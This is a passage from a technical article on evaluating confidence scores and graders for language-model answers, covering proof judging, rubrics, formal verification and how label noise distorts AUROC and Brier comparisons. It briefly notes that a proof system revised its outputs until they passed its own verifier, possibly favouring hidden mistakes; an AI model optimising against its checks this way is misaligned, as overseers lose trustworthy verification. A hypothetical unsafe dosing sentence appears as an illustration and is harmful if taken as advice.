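Amit and colleagues found that the scores of right and wrong atoms overlapped heavily in every model and task, but they don't claim to fully explain it. A short atom has few tokens for a score to draw on, whereas a line has more and counts as wrong if any part is wrong. Matching by position may also contribute. If a model skips one animal in a list, all the later ones are in the wrong position and count as errors, although high confidence in each would be justified. The gap between atoms and lines was small for DNA translation and much larger for the words collection.

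Scores based on token probabilities beat both stated confidence and P(True), and the summed log-probability ranked best. Of the recalibration methods, sorting scores into bins and replacing each score with the share of correct atoms in its bin gave the lowest calibration error. However, it made the ranking worse, because all the scores in a bin became equal. Platt scaling does not worsen the ranking in this way.

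Reasoning made errors rarer but harder to detect. Amit and colleagues compared pairs of models of the same design and size, one of them trained to reason. In their main results, reasoning raised the share of correct atoms by 78.2% and reduced calibration error by 60.8%, but lowered the AUROC by 23.3%. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.75 would fall to about 0.58. The paper's appendix gives a median fall of only about 5%, which would leave 0.71. The fall was about 2% when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to reason step by step, and 11.6% when they gave that prompt to a reasoning model. It is therefore clearer that the AUROC falls than by how much. The calibration gain came entirely from the higher accuracy, since reasoning models were no better calibrated than other equally accurate models.

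### How early errors spread

The calculation with 40 claims assumed that errors are independent, but in SALT they were not. When 15% of the earlier atoms in an answer were wrong, the next one was right only about half the time. That could just mean that some problems are hard throughout, so Amit and colleagues ran an experiment on the DNA task, where the correct value of each atom does not depend on earlier output. They replaced some right atoms with wrong ones, or wrong atoms with right ones, in a partly written answer and had the model write the next atom again.

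Errors planted in the earlier text made the next atom less likely to be correct, even though the model could have worked it out from the question alone. The accuracy of the whole preceding text had about twice the effect of the accuracy of the last ten atoms. Planting errors lowered accuracy two to seven times as much as correcting errors raised it, depending on the comparison. Length had a separate effect, most of which had appeared by about the 67th atom, but the researchers did not vary length experimentally. The planted errors were random, so a model's own mistakes may affect later atoms differently.

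When errors spread in this way, they cluster in some answers, so more answers are entirely right than a calculation assuming independent errors would predict, and the faulty ones contain more mistakes. A user who finds an error early in an answer should therefore trust the rest of it less, and scores should reflect this. Without recalibration, the average token probability had a calibration error of about 0.2 near the start of an answer and more than 0.5 near the end.

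SALT's exact matching leaves out most of what makes prose difficult. Its parts are already separated by commas or spaces, so it doesn't test how well a model splits text into claims. It has no paraphrases, no questions with several right answers and no unverifiable claims. Methods that ranked well on SALT also ranked fairly well on AIME, a mathematics competition with short answers, but the agreement with rankings on MMLU-Pro was weak. The results show that common confidence scores have trouble locating errors even when the labels are perfect, but the size of the problem in a medical summary or a biography is unknown.

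### Reasoning steps

A claim in a biography can be right or wrong by itself, but a step in a proof relies on the steps before it. If a judge estimates the chance that each step is right given that all the earlier ones are, the chance for a proof of *n* steps is

$$P(\text{all steps right}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{step } i \text{ right} \mid \text{steps } 1,\dots,i-1 \text{ right})$$

This holds without assuming independence. Averaging the steps' scores, as people do with claims, would be a mistake, because a 40-step proof with one false step would score 0.975 even though the proof fails if its conclusion depends on that step.

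A right final result does not show that the steps are right. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get *x* = −827, and on the next line gives *x* = 73, the correct answer. In another case, the problem asked for the sum of two numbers, and the solution found 7 and 22 instead of 9 and 20, but both pairs add up to 29. The last line of a proof is even weaker evidence that the steps are right, because the question already states it.

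In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) checked 237 solutions by GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to hard physics questions. The final answer was right in 154 of them, but 24 of those contained a false step. The count covers any false claim, including slips that may not have affected the argument.

Labellers often disagreed about which step contained the first error, even though the models had already divided their solutions into numbered steps. Physicists labelled most of the solutions, and two language models labelled all of them through a structured debate. The two sets of labels matched on 95.6% of final answers and on 79.3% of verdicts about whether a solution contained an error. When both sets marked a faulty step, they marked the same one only 51.4% of the time. In a pilot study, pairs of human annotators agreed on the exact step 43% of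 the time. The labels are therefore less reliable for training an estimator to identify the faulty step than for training one to predict only whether there is an error.

Judging every step separately also produces more false alarms as solutions get longer. A judge that wrongly rejects 2% of correct steps, and rejects a proof if it rejects any step, will reject 55% of correct 40-step proofs if its mistakes are independent. *LemmaBench* (2026), a test of research-level mathematics, found that its judge tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that mathematicians would ignore.

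Yeadon and colleagues found that giving the judge the reference answer, which helped so much in answer matching, helps mostly with checking the conclusion. When eight models looked for errors in the physics solutions, a trusted answer raised their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on clean solutions) from 0.637 to 0.796. The share of faulty solutions they flagged rose by 30 percentage points when the final answer was wrong, but there was no sign of improvement when the final answer was right and a step was false.

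Seven of the models then received a solution's wrong answer as the reference answer. They flagged these solutions 66 percentage points less often than when they had the true answer, and 39 points less often than when they had no answer. When a false reference answer conflicted with an error-free solution, they flagged the solution 58 points more often and usually blamed a correct step in the middle. A judge's good average score with the reference answer may therefore be weak evidence that it can check the reasoning.

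### How closely models agree with experts on proofs

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports two tests of proof grading whose results seem to contradict each other. In the first, IMO-GradingBench, models sorted 1,000 solutions to olympiad problems into four grades, from correct to incorrect, without a reference solution. Human experts had put roughly equal numbers of solutions in each grade, so guessing would match them about 25% of the time. The best model, OpenAI's o3, matched them on 54.0%. In the second test, a grader based on Gemini 2.5 Pro received a reference solution and marking guidelines. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.96 on easier problems and 0.93 on harder ones.

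The reference and the guidelines explain part of the difference. But the correlations also compare average scores for 14 models, each over 30 problems, and averaging cancels out many mistakes on single proofs. The automatic grader could therefore rank the models well without being reliable on any one proof. Luong and colleagues report that it sometimes missed major logical errors and marked down unusual but correct solutions, and they recommend having people verify individual grades. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) did find the grader consistent with blind expert scores over two full runs. Such a grader can help compare models, but an estimator has to be right about single proofs.

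A more recent test kept to single proofs. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and planted errors in them, producing 48 solutions that deserved different marks from 0 to 7. They measured agreement by quadratic weighted kappa:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{49}$$

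*O*ᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave *i* marks and the other *j*, and *E*ᵢⱼ is how often that would happen by chance. A disagreement of three marks counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one. Two experts reached an agreement of 0.76. They gave the same mark on 58% of solutions and marks at most one apart on 85%. Across 14 models, a single verdict or a vote over 16 verdicts stayed below 0.70 even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and reached at most 0.53 without them. Some small models did worse with the extra material because they could not follow the reference solution.

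Ospanov and colleagues had a model argue for each possible mark and then rate how fair each argument was, with more attempts for the most promising marks. This raised agreement for Gemini 3 Pro from about 0.46 with a vote to 0.63, but agreement for DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed at 0.66. The test covered only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between methods mean little.

Results elsewhere range from encouraging to poor. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) cites a theoretical computer science test in which a judge with a reference proof agreed with experts on over 90% of 100 proofs. The benchmark's own judge had no reference proof, but one of the researchers checked ten GPT-5.5 proofs it had accepted and found all ten correct. In LemmaBench, by contrast, mathematicians confirmed only 67% to 83% of the proofs the judge had accepted, depending on the model, after reviewing 44 in total. Experts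 also disagree with each other. In *GTBench* (2026), a graph theory test, agreement between pairs of experts (measured by kappa) ranged from 0.48 to 0.77. All these tests predate the strongest models now available, which may grade better.

Stricter grading often only replaces one kind of error with another. *Ramanujan Challenge Results* (2026) describes a checking procedure that reduced one model's false acceptances of research-level proofs by a factor of up to 2.5. The procedure also rejected more correct proofs, so overall agreement with people did not improve, although it rose from 54.2% to 63.3% for proofs that relied on computer code. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found a similar trade-off with panels of judges. Requiring every judge to accept a proof produces fewer false acceptances than a majority vote but rejects more correct proofs.

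Another approach is to look for faults instead of scoring every step. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to list the problems in a proof and then score it 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor errors and 0 if it was fatally flawed. Experts had scored the training proofs, and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its score was to theirs. But it could receive the full reward for scoring a bad proof correctly even if the faults it listed did not exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, a meta-verifier, to check whether the listed faults were real and justified the score.

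To label new proofs without human graders, the verifier was run many times on each proof. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score passed the meta-verifier's check, the proof received that score. If no run found a genuine fault, the proof received a 1. One confirmed fatal error therefore outweighs any number of favourable verdicts, which suits proofs better than averaging the scores.

Shao and colleagues state that these labels agreed well with experts, but give no figure. They also report that the quality of the verifier's fault lists rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the meta-verifier supplied those scores. The best outside evidence comes from 24 problems in three competitions. Experts judged that the system fully solved 20 of them, and its proofs for those 20 had passed all 64 of its own checks. But the system had kept revising its proofs to pass those checks, which could have favoured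 proofs with hard-to-spot mistakes.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Translating a proof into a formal language removes the need for a judge. In Lean, the most widely used of these languages in AI research, the writer writes the theorem and every step in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. The result is as clear-cut as checking a multiple-choice answer, even though the proof can take any form.

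This matters most for proofs too long for anyone to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A judge that scored a proof of that length line by line, with one false alarm per million lines, would reject about 17 correct lines.

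People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is that all zeros of the zeta function, apart from those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have a real part of ½. For a complex number *s* with a real part above 1, the function equals the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and it has no zeros there. A formal statement that mistakenly covered only that region would be trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it. For a famous conjecture, many mathematicians can read the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof.

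For an ordinary question, a language model may have to write the formal statement, and fewer people will check it. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five formal-proof benchmarks that found 4,833 problems, including vacuously true statements, which inflate scores, and unprovable ones, which lower them. The survey also cites a system that translates a model's answer into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. Even with this check, only 84.5% of the answers the system accepted were right.

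Failing to find a formal proof is weaker evidence than finding one, because the theorem may be true and the written proof sound even if the translation was wrong or the search ran out of time. Finding a formal proof does not validate the written one if the two use different arguments. An estimator can therefore give a high score to a theorem with a formal proof and a checked statement, but needs another method for the rest. *FaithSieve* (2026) uses formal checks as evidence while a model looks for the first wrong step in an ordinary proof.

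### Rubric criteria

Advice has no formal language, and often no single right answer. A rubric divides the grading into yes-or-no questions for a judge, such as whether the reply names the warning signs that require a doctor. SciPredict's seven criteria for the experiment on mice are one such rubric. The judge marks each criterion, and the total is the answer's score.

The most thorough comparison of model and expert grading in this section covers university mathematics, where right and wrong are clearer than in advice. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models write more than 1,300 proofs for 272 problems. A language model drafted a rubric for each problem, and experts revised it. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours grading the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Seven models graded the same proofs.

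| Grader | Proofs passed | Share of the experts' fails that it passed |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 67.7% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% |

DeepSeek-V3 came closest to the experts' pass rate, but only because its mistakes partly cancelled out. It passed about four in ten of the proofs the experts had failed, and failed 12.3% of those they had passed. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, passed 38% of the faulty proofs.

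The errors also depended on the subject. In combinatorics, Llama 4 Maverick's scores were 0.36 too high on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's were 0.30 too high. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 too low, probably because they marked proofs down for omitting steps that experts take for granted. A single recalibration curve for all subjects would not correct either error.

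A more detailed rubric did not solve the problem. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a second rubric that penalised the use of advanced theorems without proof, its correlation with the experts was 0.67, compared with 0.69 under the first. The experts had graded only with the first rubric, so the test could not show whether the second was better, but it does show that the new instructions hardly changed the judge's scores. In the German law exams reported in *SoK*, GPT-5 did grade more like humans with a grading scheme than with no scheme.

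An answer's score on the criteria can differ from its correctness in two ways. First, a judge may award points that the answer has not earned. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its own grader, ProofGrader, sometimes gave high marks to wrong proofs that had the same sections and lemmas as the rubric. In one case, a model claimed that a certain function was never negative, which simple counterexamples disprove. ProofGrader tended to treat false claims of this kind as missing justification and gave partial credit, even when the whole method depended on them.

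Second, the rubric may be incomplete. Suppose a parent asks how to give a child a fever medicine, and the rubric awards two points each for asking the child's weight, stating the time between doses, giving the daily limit, warning about other products with the same ingredient, and saying when to call a doctor. A reply does all five, then adds that doubling the dose is safe if the fever persists. A judge that applies every criterion correctly will give this reply ten out of ten, even though it could poison the child, because no criterion covers the dangerous sentence.

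Checking the reply claim by claim would expose the false advice about doubling the dose, but would not reveal the missing warning, because an omission leaves no claim to check. The rubric catches the missing warning but not the false advice. For advice, it therefore makes sense to use both methods, and to let certain faults fail the answer regardless of its points. This rule still depends on the judge recognising the fault.

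To turn a rubric total into the probability that advice is safe to follow, a builder needs experts to judge each answer as a whole, as acceptable or not, without adding up points. The builder can then use those verdicts to estimate, separately for each subject, how likely an answer with a given total is to be acceptable.

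## Testing the estimator when the labels are imperfect

Experts' verdicts on whole answers are the best labels for advice, but experts disagree with each other, and most tests of estimators use cheaper graders that make more mistakes. Measured performance therefore reflects errors in the labels as well as the estimator's own. When the estimator's score conflicts with the label, either may be wrong, but the AUROC and the Brier score always penalize the estimator. When both are wrong in the same direction, these metrics reward the estimator for its error.

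Amit and colleagues avoided imperfect labels by using tasks that have exactly one correct output, but explanations and advice cannot be tested that way. For those, a tester needs to know how label errors affect the results, which depends mainly on whether the errors are related to the estimator's scores.

### Random labelling errors

Suppose the grader gives the wrong label with probability *p*, whatever score the estimator gave the answer. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, show that the measured AUROC is then

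$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

With *p* = 0.1, a true AUROC of 0.80 is measured as 0.80 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.74. An AUROC of 0.5 does not change, because random scores perform at chance under any labels.

To derive the formula, pick one answer labelled right and one labelled wrong, and assume that half of all answers really are right. Each of the two labels is then mistaken with probability *p*, which leaves three possibilities:

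- Both labels are correct, with probability (1 − *p*)². The answer labelled right scores higher with probability AUROC.
- Both labels are mistaken, with probability *p*². The pair is really the other way round, so the answer labelled right scores higher with probability 1 − AUROC.
- One label is mistaken, with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The two answers are then both right or both wrong, so each is equally likely to score higher.

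Adding these up gives

$$\text{AUROC}\,(1-p)^2 + (1-\text{AUROC})\,p^2 + p(1-p) = \text{AUROC}\,(1-2p) + p$$

The formula fails when the base rate is far from one half. Suppose 900 of 1,000 answers are right, and the grader mislabels 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. It then labels 90 right answers as wrong and 10 wrong answers as right. Only 1.2% of the 820 answers labelled right are actually wrong, but half of the 180 labelled wrong are actually right.

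Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula that covers this case. If α is the share of answers labelled right that are really wrong, and β the share of answers labelled wrong that are really right, then

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,\text{AUROC} + \frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}$$

In the example, α is 0.012 and β is 0.5, so a true AUROC of 0.80 gives a measured AUROC of 0.488 × 0.80 + 0.256, or about 0.65. When half the answers are correct, α and β both equal *p*, and the formula reduces to the simpler one. The table shows the effect of 10% random errors at several base rates.

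| Answers that are really right | Answers labelled wrong that are really right | A true AUROC of 0.80 reads as | A perfect estimator reads as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 21% | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 50% | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 95% | 68% | 0.59 | 0.66 |

If a model improves from 70% to 95% correct and the grader stays the same, every estimator will seem to get worse even if its true AUROC has not changed.

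*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) proves that, on average, random label errors do not change the order of the estimators, as long as the labels are better than chance. But the errors shrink the gaps between estimators. At a 90% base rate with 10% errors, a true AUROC difference of 0.04 becomes about 0.02, and detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many answers.

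Label errors also distort measured calibration. If an answer has a 0.9 chance of being correct, a grader that errs at random 10% of the time will mark it correct with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. A perfectly calibrated score of 0.9 then looks overconfident, and Platt scaling fitted to these labels would wrongly lower it to about 0.82. Adding more labels from the same grader would reduce the variance of the fitted curve but not this bias.

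Changing the grader can shift the base rate far more than the AUROC. In *The Alignment Tax* (2026), a word-overlap grader labelled 25.9% of the answers to 790 questions as right, while a small Llama judge labelled 54.6% as right. The AUROC of one estimator rose only from 0.571 to 0.599. If an estimator's scores averaged 0.5, they would look 24 points too high on average against the first grader's labels and 5 points too low against the second's.

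### Errors that the estimator and the grader share

Label errors do more harm when they depend on something that also affects the estimator's scores. The best-documented example is answer length.

Many studies have graded answers by ROUGE-L, which finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in the answer and the reference. The usual version, F1, is twice the length of that series divided by the total number of words in the two texts. If the reference is "Canberra", the answer "Canberra" scores 1. "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is also correct, but its extra words lower its score to 2 × 1/(1 + 6), or 0.29, which is below both common pass marks, 0.3 and 0.5.

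An estimator that multiplies token probabilities also gives long answers low scores. Its low score for the sentence about Canberra matches the grader's mistaken label, so the test counts the score as a success.

Grading errors that depend on answer length can make a useless estimator look useful. Suppose a model gives 100 short and 100 long answers, and half of each are correct. An estimator that scores every short answer above every long one has a true AUROC of 0.5. If the grader marks half of the correct long answers wrong and makes no other mistakes, it labels 50 short and 25 long answers correct, and 50 short and 75 long answers wrong. The measured AUROC is then 0.63. Random grading errors would have left it at 0.5 on average.

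Santilli and colleagues tested how much the choice of grader matters. They ran eight estimators on four models of about 7 billion parameters and four sets of factual questions, then graded the same answers in seven ways. Some graders measured shared words, some compared embeddings, and others used a language model to compare the answer with the reference. Changing only the grader changed the ranking of the estimators.

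Four people labeled each of 450 answers by Qwen2.5-7B to show which graders to trust, and the language-model graders agreed with them best. Answer length alone was competitive with the real estimators when word-overlap or embedding graders supplied the labels, but it came last when language models did. Several estimators' scores and several graders' errors were correlated with length, which explains why some estimators had looked better than they were.

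The distortion can be large. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared ROUGE-L labels with labels from a GPT-4o mini judge. For Mistral-7B's answers to real search queries, the AUROC of perplexity, a score based on the mean log-probability, was 0.852 with ROUGE-L and 0.584 with the judge. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop because it divides the difference by the lower value; relative to the ROUGE-L value, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy fell less, from 0.836 to 0.729, which moved it from fourth place among six estimators to first. On trivia questions answered by Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy's AUROC rose from 0.769 with ROUGE-L to 0.832 with the judge.

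The same paper reports that simple measures such as the mean and standard deviation of answer length rival methods like semantic entropy. This seems to conflict with Santilli and colleagues, who found length to be a poor estimator once language models did the grading. The standard deviation may perform well because it is computed over several samples and so picks up some of the disagreement between them. Models may also give longer, less focused answers to questions they can't answer correctly, which would make length a real signal on some questions.

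Length is the easiest shared factor to measure, but others can also affect both the estimator's score and the correctness label. Rare words can lower an answer's token probabilities and reduce its overlap with the reference. A judge and an estimator built on the same language model may make the same factual errors or favor the same writing style. Santilli and colleagues specifically warn against using the same model for both.

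Their annotators compared each answer with the reference and had instructions not to use their own knowledge or look anything up, so if the reference was wrong or incomplete, the human label was probably wrong too. A judge that made the same mistake would have appeared to agree perfectly with people.

### Picking a grader that flatters a method

If rankings depend on the grader, a researcher can make a method look better, perhaps without realising it, by choosing a grader that ranks it higher. To measure how large this effect can be, Ielanskyi and colleagues counted how often each of 14 estimators ranked in the top three on question-answering tests, first with results averaged over many judges and then with whichever grader gave that estimator the best results.

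| Estimator | Top three with averaged judges | Top three with the most favourable grader |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest token log-probability | 12.5% | 50.0% |
| Perplexity | 12.5% | 44.4% |
| Semantic entropy | 12.5% | 33.3% |
| Length of the answer | 31.2% | 56.2% |
| P(True) | 25.0% | 37.5% |

The favourable grader helped 13 of the 14 methods. Even answer length could be made to look like one of the best methods on most of the tests.

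Some differences between graders come from software. In widely used implementations, BLEU, another word-overlap measure, gives zero if the answer or the reference has fewer than four words. ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, gives zero if either has fewer than two. Most references in these tests have only one or two words, so an answer identical to its reference can score zero.

Ielanskyi and colleagues grade the answers with several judges that differ in model, prompt and randomness. They compute the AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC was as high as 0.04, which is as large as many of the differences between published methods. Using four judges roughly halved it, and adding more than about ten helped little. The grading for all their experiments cost about $40, because each judge only had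 to write yes or no.

Averaging reduces errors that vary from judge to judge, but it cannot remove a mistake they all make. Kohli's panel of nine judges carried about as much information as two independent judges, which shows how common shared mistakes can be. The spread of 0.04 came from repeated draws from a fixed pool of judges, so it measures how much those judges disagree and could be small even if all of them were wrong.

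A tester can also use disagreement among the judges to find questions whose reference answers need correcting. Ielanskyi and colleagues read the 15 TriviaQA questions on which the judges disagreed most and found that most of them had obviously faulty labels. One question asked who became prime minister of Canada "in November last year". Another asked what kind of animal the margay and the caracal are, and its reference answer was "(Wild) at", presumably a garbled "wild cat".

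### Labels that select the wrong confidence scores

Wrong labels can also lead a builder to deploy the wrong scores. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* traces this problem from the grader's mistake to its practical consequences.

In the pilot study, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B answered short factual questions and stated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers considered keeping this raw confidence, replacing it with a constant, or recalibrating the available confidence scores. They recalibrated with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. For each of the six pairings of model and dataset, they graded answers by exact match, fitted the curves on one set of questions, and selected the option with the lowest Brier score on another set. They selected recalibrated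 scores for four pairings and the constant for two.

People labeled the answers to a third set of questions only after these choices were fixed. They could judge 141 of the answers right or wrong. When exact match was used to grade those 141, the selected options had a Brier score 0.239 lower than raw confidence, which looked like a large improvement. With human labels, their score was 0.103 higher (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166), so the selected options were worse than raw confidence.

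Exact match accepted none of the 26 wrong answers but rejected 48 of the 115 right ones, so its labels gave a base rate of 48%, compared with 82% from human judgments. Scores fitted to such labels will be too low. If a system accepted only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, using the selected scores instead of raw confidence would make it accept 57.4 fewer right answers per 100 and reject only 7.8 more wrong ones.

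The researchers explain the reversal with an identity for the Brier score. Let *p*ₐᵢ and *p*_bᵢ be the confidence that options *a* and *b* give to answer *i*, *Y*ᵢ the human label, and *s*ᵢ the grader's label. Let Δ be the Brier score of *a* minus that of *b*, so that a negative value favours *a*. With *n* answers,

$$\Delta_{\text{grader}} - \Delta_{\text{human}} = -\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_{ai}-p_{bi})(s_i-Y_i)$$

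In the pilot, exact match rejected one right answer, so the grader's label was 0 and the human label was 1. The raw confidence was 1.00, and isotonic recalibration lowered it to 0.72. With the human label, the squared errors for the recalibrated and raw confidences are 0.28² = 0.078 and 0 respectively, which favours raw confidence by 0.078. With the grader's label, they are 0.72² = 0.518 and 1, which favours recalibration by 0.482. The wrong label therefore shifts the comparison by 0.560 in favour of recalibration. The identity gives the same figure, since −2 × (0.72 − 1.00) × (0 − 1) = −0.56.

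A label error has no effect on the comparison if both options give the answer the same confidence. Otherwise, it shifts the comparison in proportion to the gap between the two confidences, and errors that favour the same option add up. In the pilot, the total shift was 0.239 + 0.103 = 0.342. For 48 errors among 141 answers to produce this shift, the selected scores must have been an average of 0.50 lower than raw confidence on the answers that exact match wrongly rejected.

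A grader's error rate alone does not show whether its errors will lead a builder to the wrong choice. In one pairing, the errors of a judge that marked answers on a five-point scale led to the wrong choice in every run. When the researchers shuffled those errors among answers with the same human label, which left the error rate unchanged, only 8.2% of the shuffles led to the wrong choice.

Only the pilot gives evidence of a complete reversal. On 255 new questions, with a single option selected for both models, raw confidence was still ahead when scored with human labels, but only by 0.017 (interval −0.031 to 0.060). The difference was clear only if replies such as "I don't know" counted as wrong. Exact match still misleadingly put the selected option ahead by 0.121.

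### Grading with outside evidence

Judges given only a reference cannot recognise a correct answer that the reference omits. The same researchers therefore built FactForm, a grader that can also use outside evidence. A language model first writes Wikipedia search queries and summarises the results in a short note. It is given only the question at this stage, so the answer cannot influence which evidence it collects. A judge then reads the question, references, note and answer, and fills in a form with fixed options.

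A program turns the form into a score. An answer that matches a reference gets 1. An answer that doesn't match gets 1 if the note supports it and 0 if the note contradicts it. If there is no relevant evidence, the judge's own knowledge determines whether the answer gets 0.75, 0.5 or 0. A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter. The judge's overall estimate that the answer is right makes up a tenth of the final score.

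The researchers fixed the design before testing it on 998 new answers, which came from systems ranging from an older question-answering model to GPT-4. People looked up the facts for 400 of these answers, including every one on which FactForm disagreed with a reference-based judge. The researchers weighted the 400 so that the results would represent all 998.

FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. Balanced error is the average of the mean score given to wrong answers and the mean shortfall from 1 on right answers. FactForm's AUROC was 0.985, and the highest among the other graders was 0.930. Nearly all the improvement came from giving right answers higher scores. FactForm gave wrong answers a mean score of 0.073, compared with 0.027 from the strictest judge. In one case, a loosely worded note about the Beaufort wind scale led it to accept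 force 9 as a gale, when the correct answer was force 8.

Some of the gain comes from the evidence alone. Adding the note to the ordinary judges' prompts lowered their balanced errors to between 0.095 and 0.097. The advantage also depended on the judge model. With GPT-6.1 Terra instead of DeepSeek, FactForm's balanced error was 0.071 and the ordinary judges' errors were about 0.05 on the answers that all the graders scored, though the difference was not statistically significant. The reference-based judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts was also more accurate than FactForm on answers that the dataset's labels marked right. FactForm costs about four times as much per answer as an ordinary judge, so it is mainly worth using where references are old or incomplete.

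It is less clear that FactForm leads to better choices of confidence scores. On the pilot and follow-up answers, it selected raw confidence, the best option by human labels, but the researchers had used those answers to develop FactForm. On the new answers, FactForm and six of the eight other graders selected isotonic recalibration, which was slightly worse than Platt scaling. The tests also covered only short factual answers in English, so they provide little evidence about explanations or advice.

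### A test across several domains

Builders usually want to know whether an estimator will work in several domains, such as medical advice, contract law and database queries. Each domain may have a different base rate and grader, so comparisons between them can go wrong in all the ways described above.

The tester should fix the definition of a correct answer, the grader and its pass mark before seeing any estimator's results, because changing them later makes it easy to favour one method. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) tested 45 estimators on the same 1,959 responses per model and changed only which type of error counted, either conflicts with the source text or statements with no basis in it. On some measures, the estimators that ranked high for one type tended to rank low for the other.

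The labels should not come from the model whose answers are being scored, or from any model that the estimator uses. Where each question has one specific answer, matching by a model from another family is a good choice. Even then, people should check a random sample of the answers labelled right and another of those labelled wrong, looking up the facts where possible. The mistakes in the two samples give estimates of α and β for Menon and colleagues' formula, which can be solved for the true AUROC:

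$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{noisy}} - (\alpha+\beta)/2}{1-\alpha-\beta}$$

In the FactForm study, about 4% of the answers that the dataset marked right were wrong, and about 30% of those it marked wrong were right. Correcting for those error rates raises a measured AUROC of 0.70 to about 0.80. The correction is valid only if the label errors are unrelated to the estimator's scores. To check, the tester can compare the correct answers that were marked wrong with those that were marked right. If the ones marked wrong are longer or have lower scores, the errors are not random, and the tester needs better labels instead of a correction.

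Evaluations should report results and base rates separately for each domain. In Ielanskyi and colleagues' experiments, the share of right answers was 58% for a small Phi model on TriviaQA and 96% for a Qwen model on SQuAD, where the answers are in a given passage. With 5% random label errors, an estimator with a true AUROC of 0.80 in both cases would have a measured AUROC of 0.77 in the first and 0.63 in the second. Averaging over domains also hides real differences, such as the gap between Python and Java for functional entropy. When Ielanskyi and colleagues rated estimators by how often they beat each other on question answering, constrained writing and code, no method was best on all of them.

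Each table of results should include trivial baselines. For AUROC, answer length is an essential baseline, with separate data used to choose whether shorter or longer answers score higher. For the Brier score, the baseline is a constant equal to the domain's base rate. A predictor given only the question is also useful, because it can learn which topics are hard. An estimator that does no better than these baselines may still have a high AUROC, but it has learned little about whether a particular answer is right.

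To see how the estimator handles unfamiliar questions, the tester should hold out one domain completely, even when choosing prompts and thresholds, and repeat this for each domain. Two datasets of trivia questions count as one domain, because predictors often transfer between similar datasets but fail on dissimilar ones.

Every figure needs a confidence interval, which testers commonly calculate with the bootstrap. This method draws many new test sets at random from the original one, with repetition, and recalculates the result for each. It should draw whole questions with all their answers, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. To compare two estimators, the tester should calculate the difference in their results on each draw. Even with 790 questions, the 95% interval for the AUROC of 0.571 in *The Alignment Tax* ran from 0.526 to 0.617. Precision depends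 mostly on how many answers have the rarer label, and if 96% of answers are correct, 1,000 answers include only about 40 wrong ones. These intervals do not cover errors in the labels, so the tester should also report how much the result changes from judge to judge.

Finally, results for ranking and recalibration belong in separate columns. For each held-out domain, the tester can report the AUROC and calibration error of the original scores, then the calibration error after recalibration and the number of graded answers used to recalibrate. Those answers must not be reused for the test. Choosing among several recalibration methods requires a third set of graded answers, as in the FactForm study.

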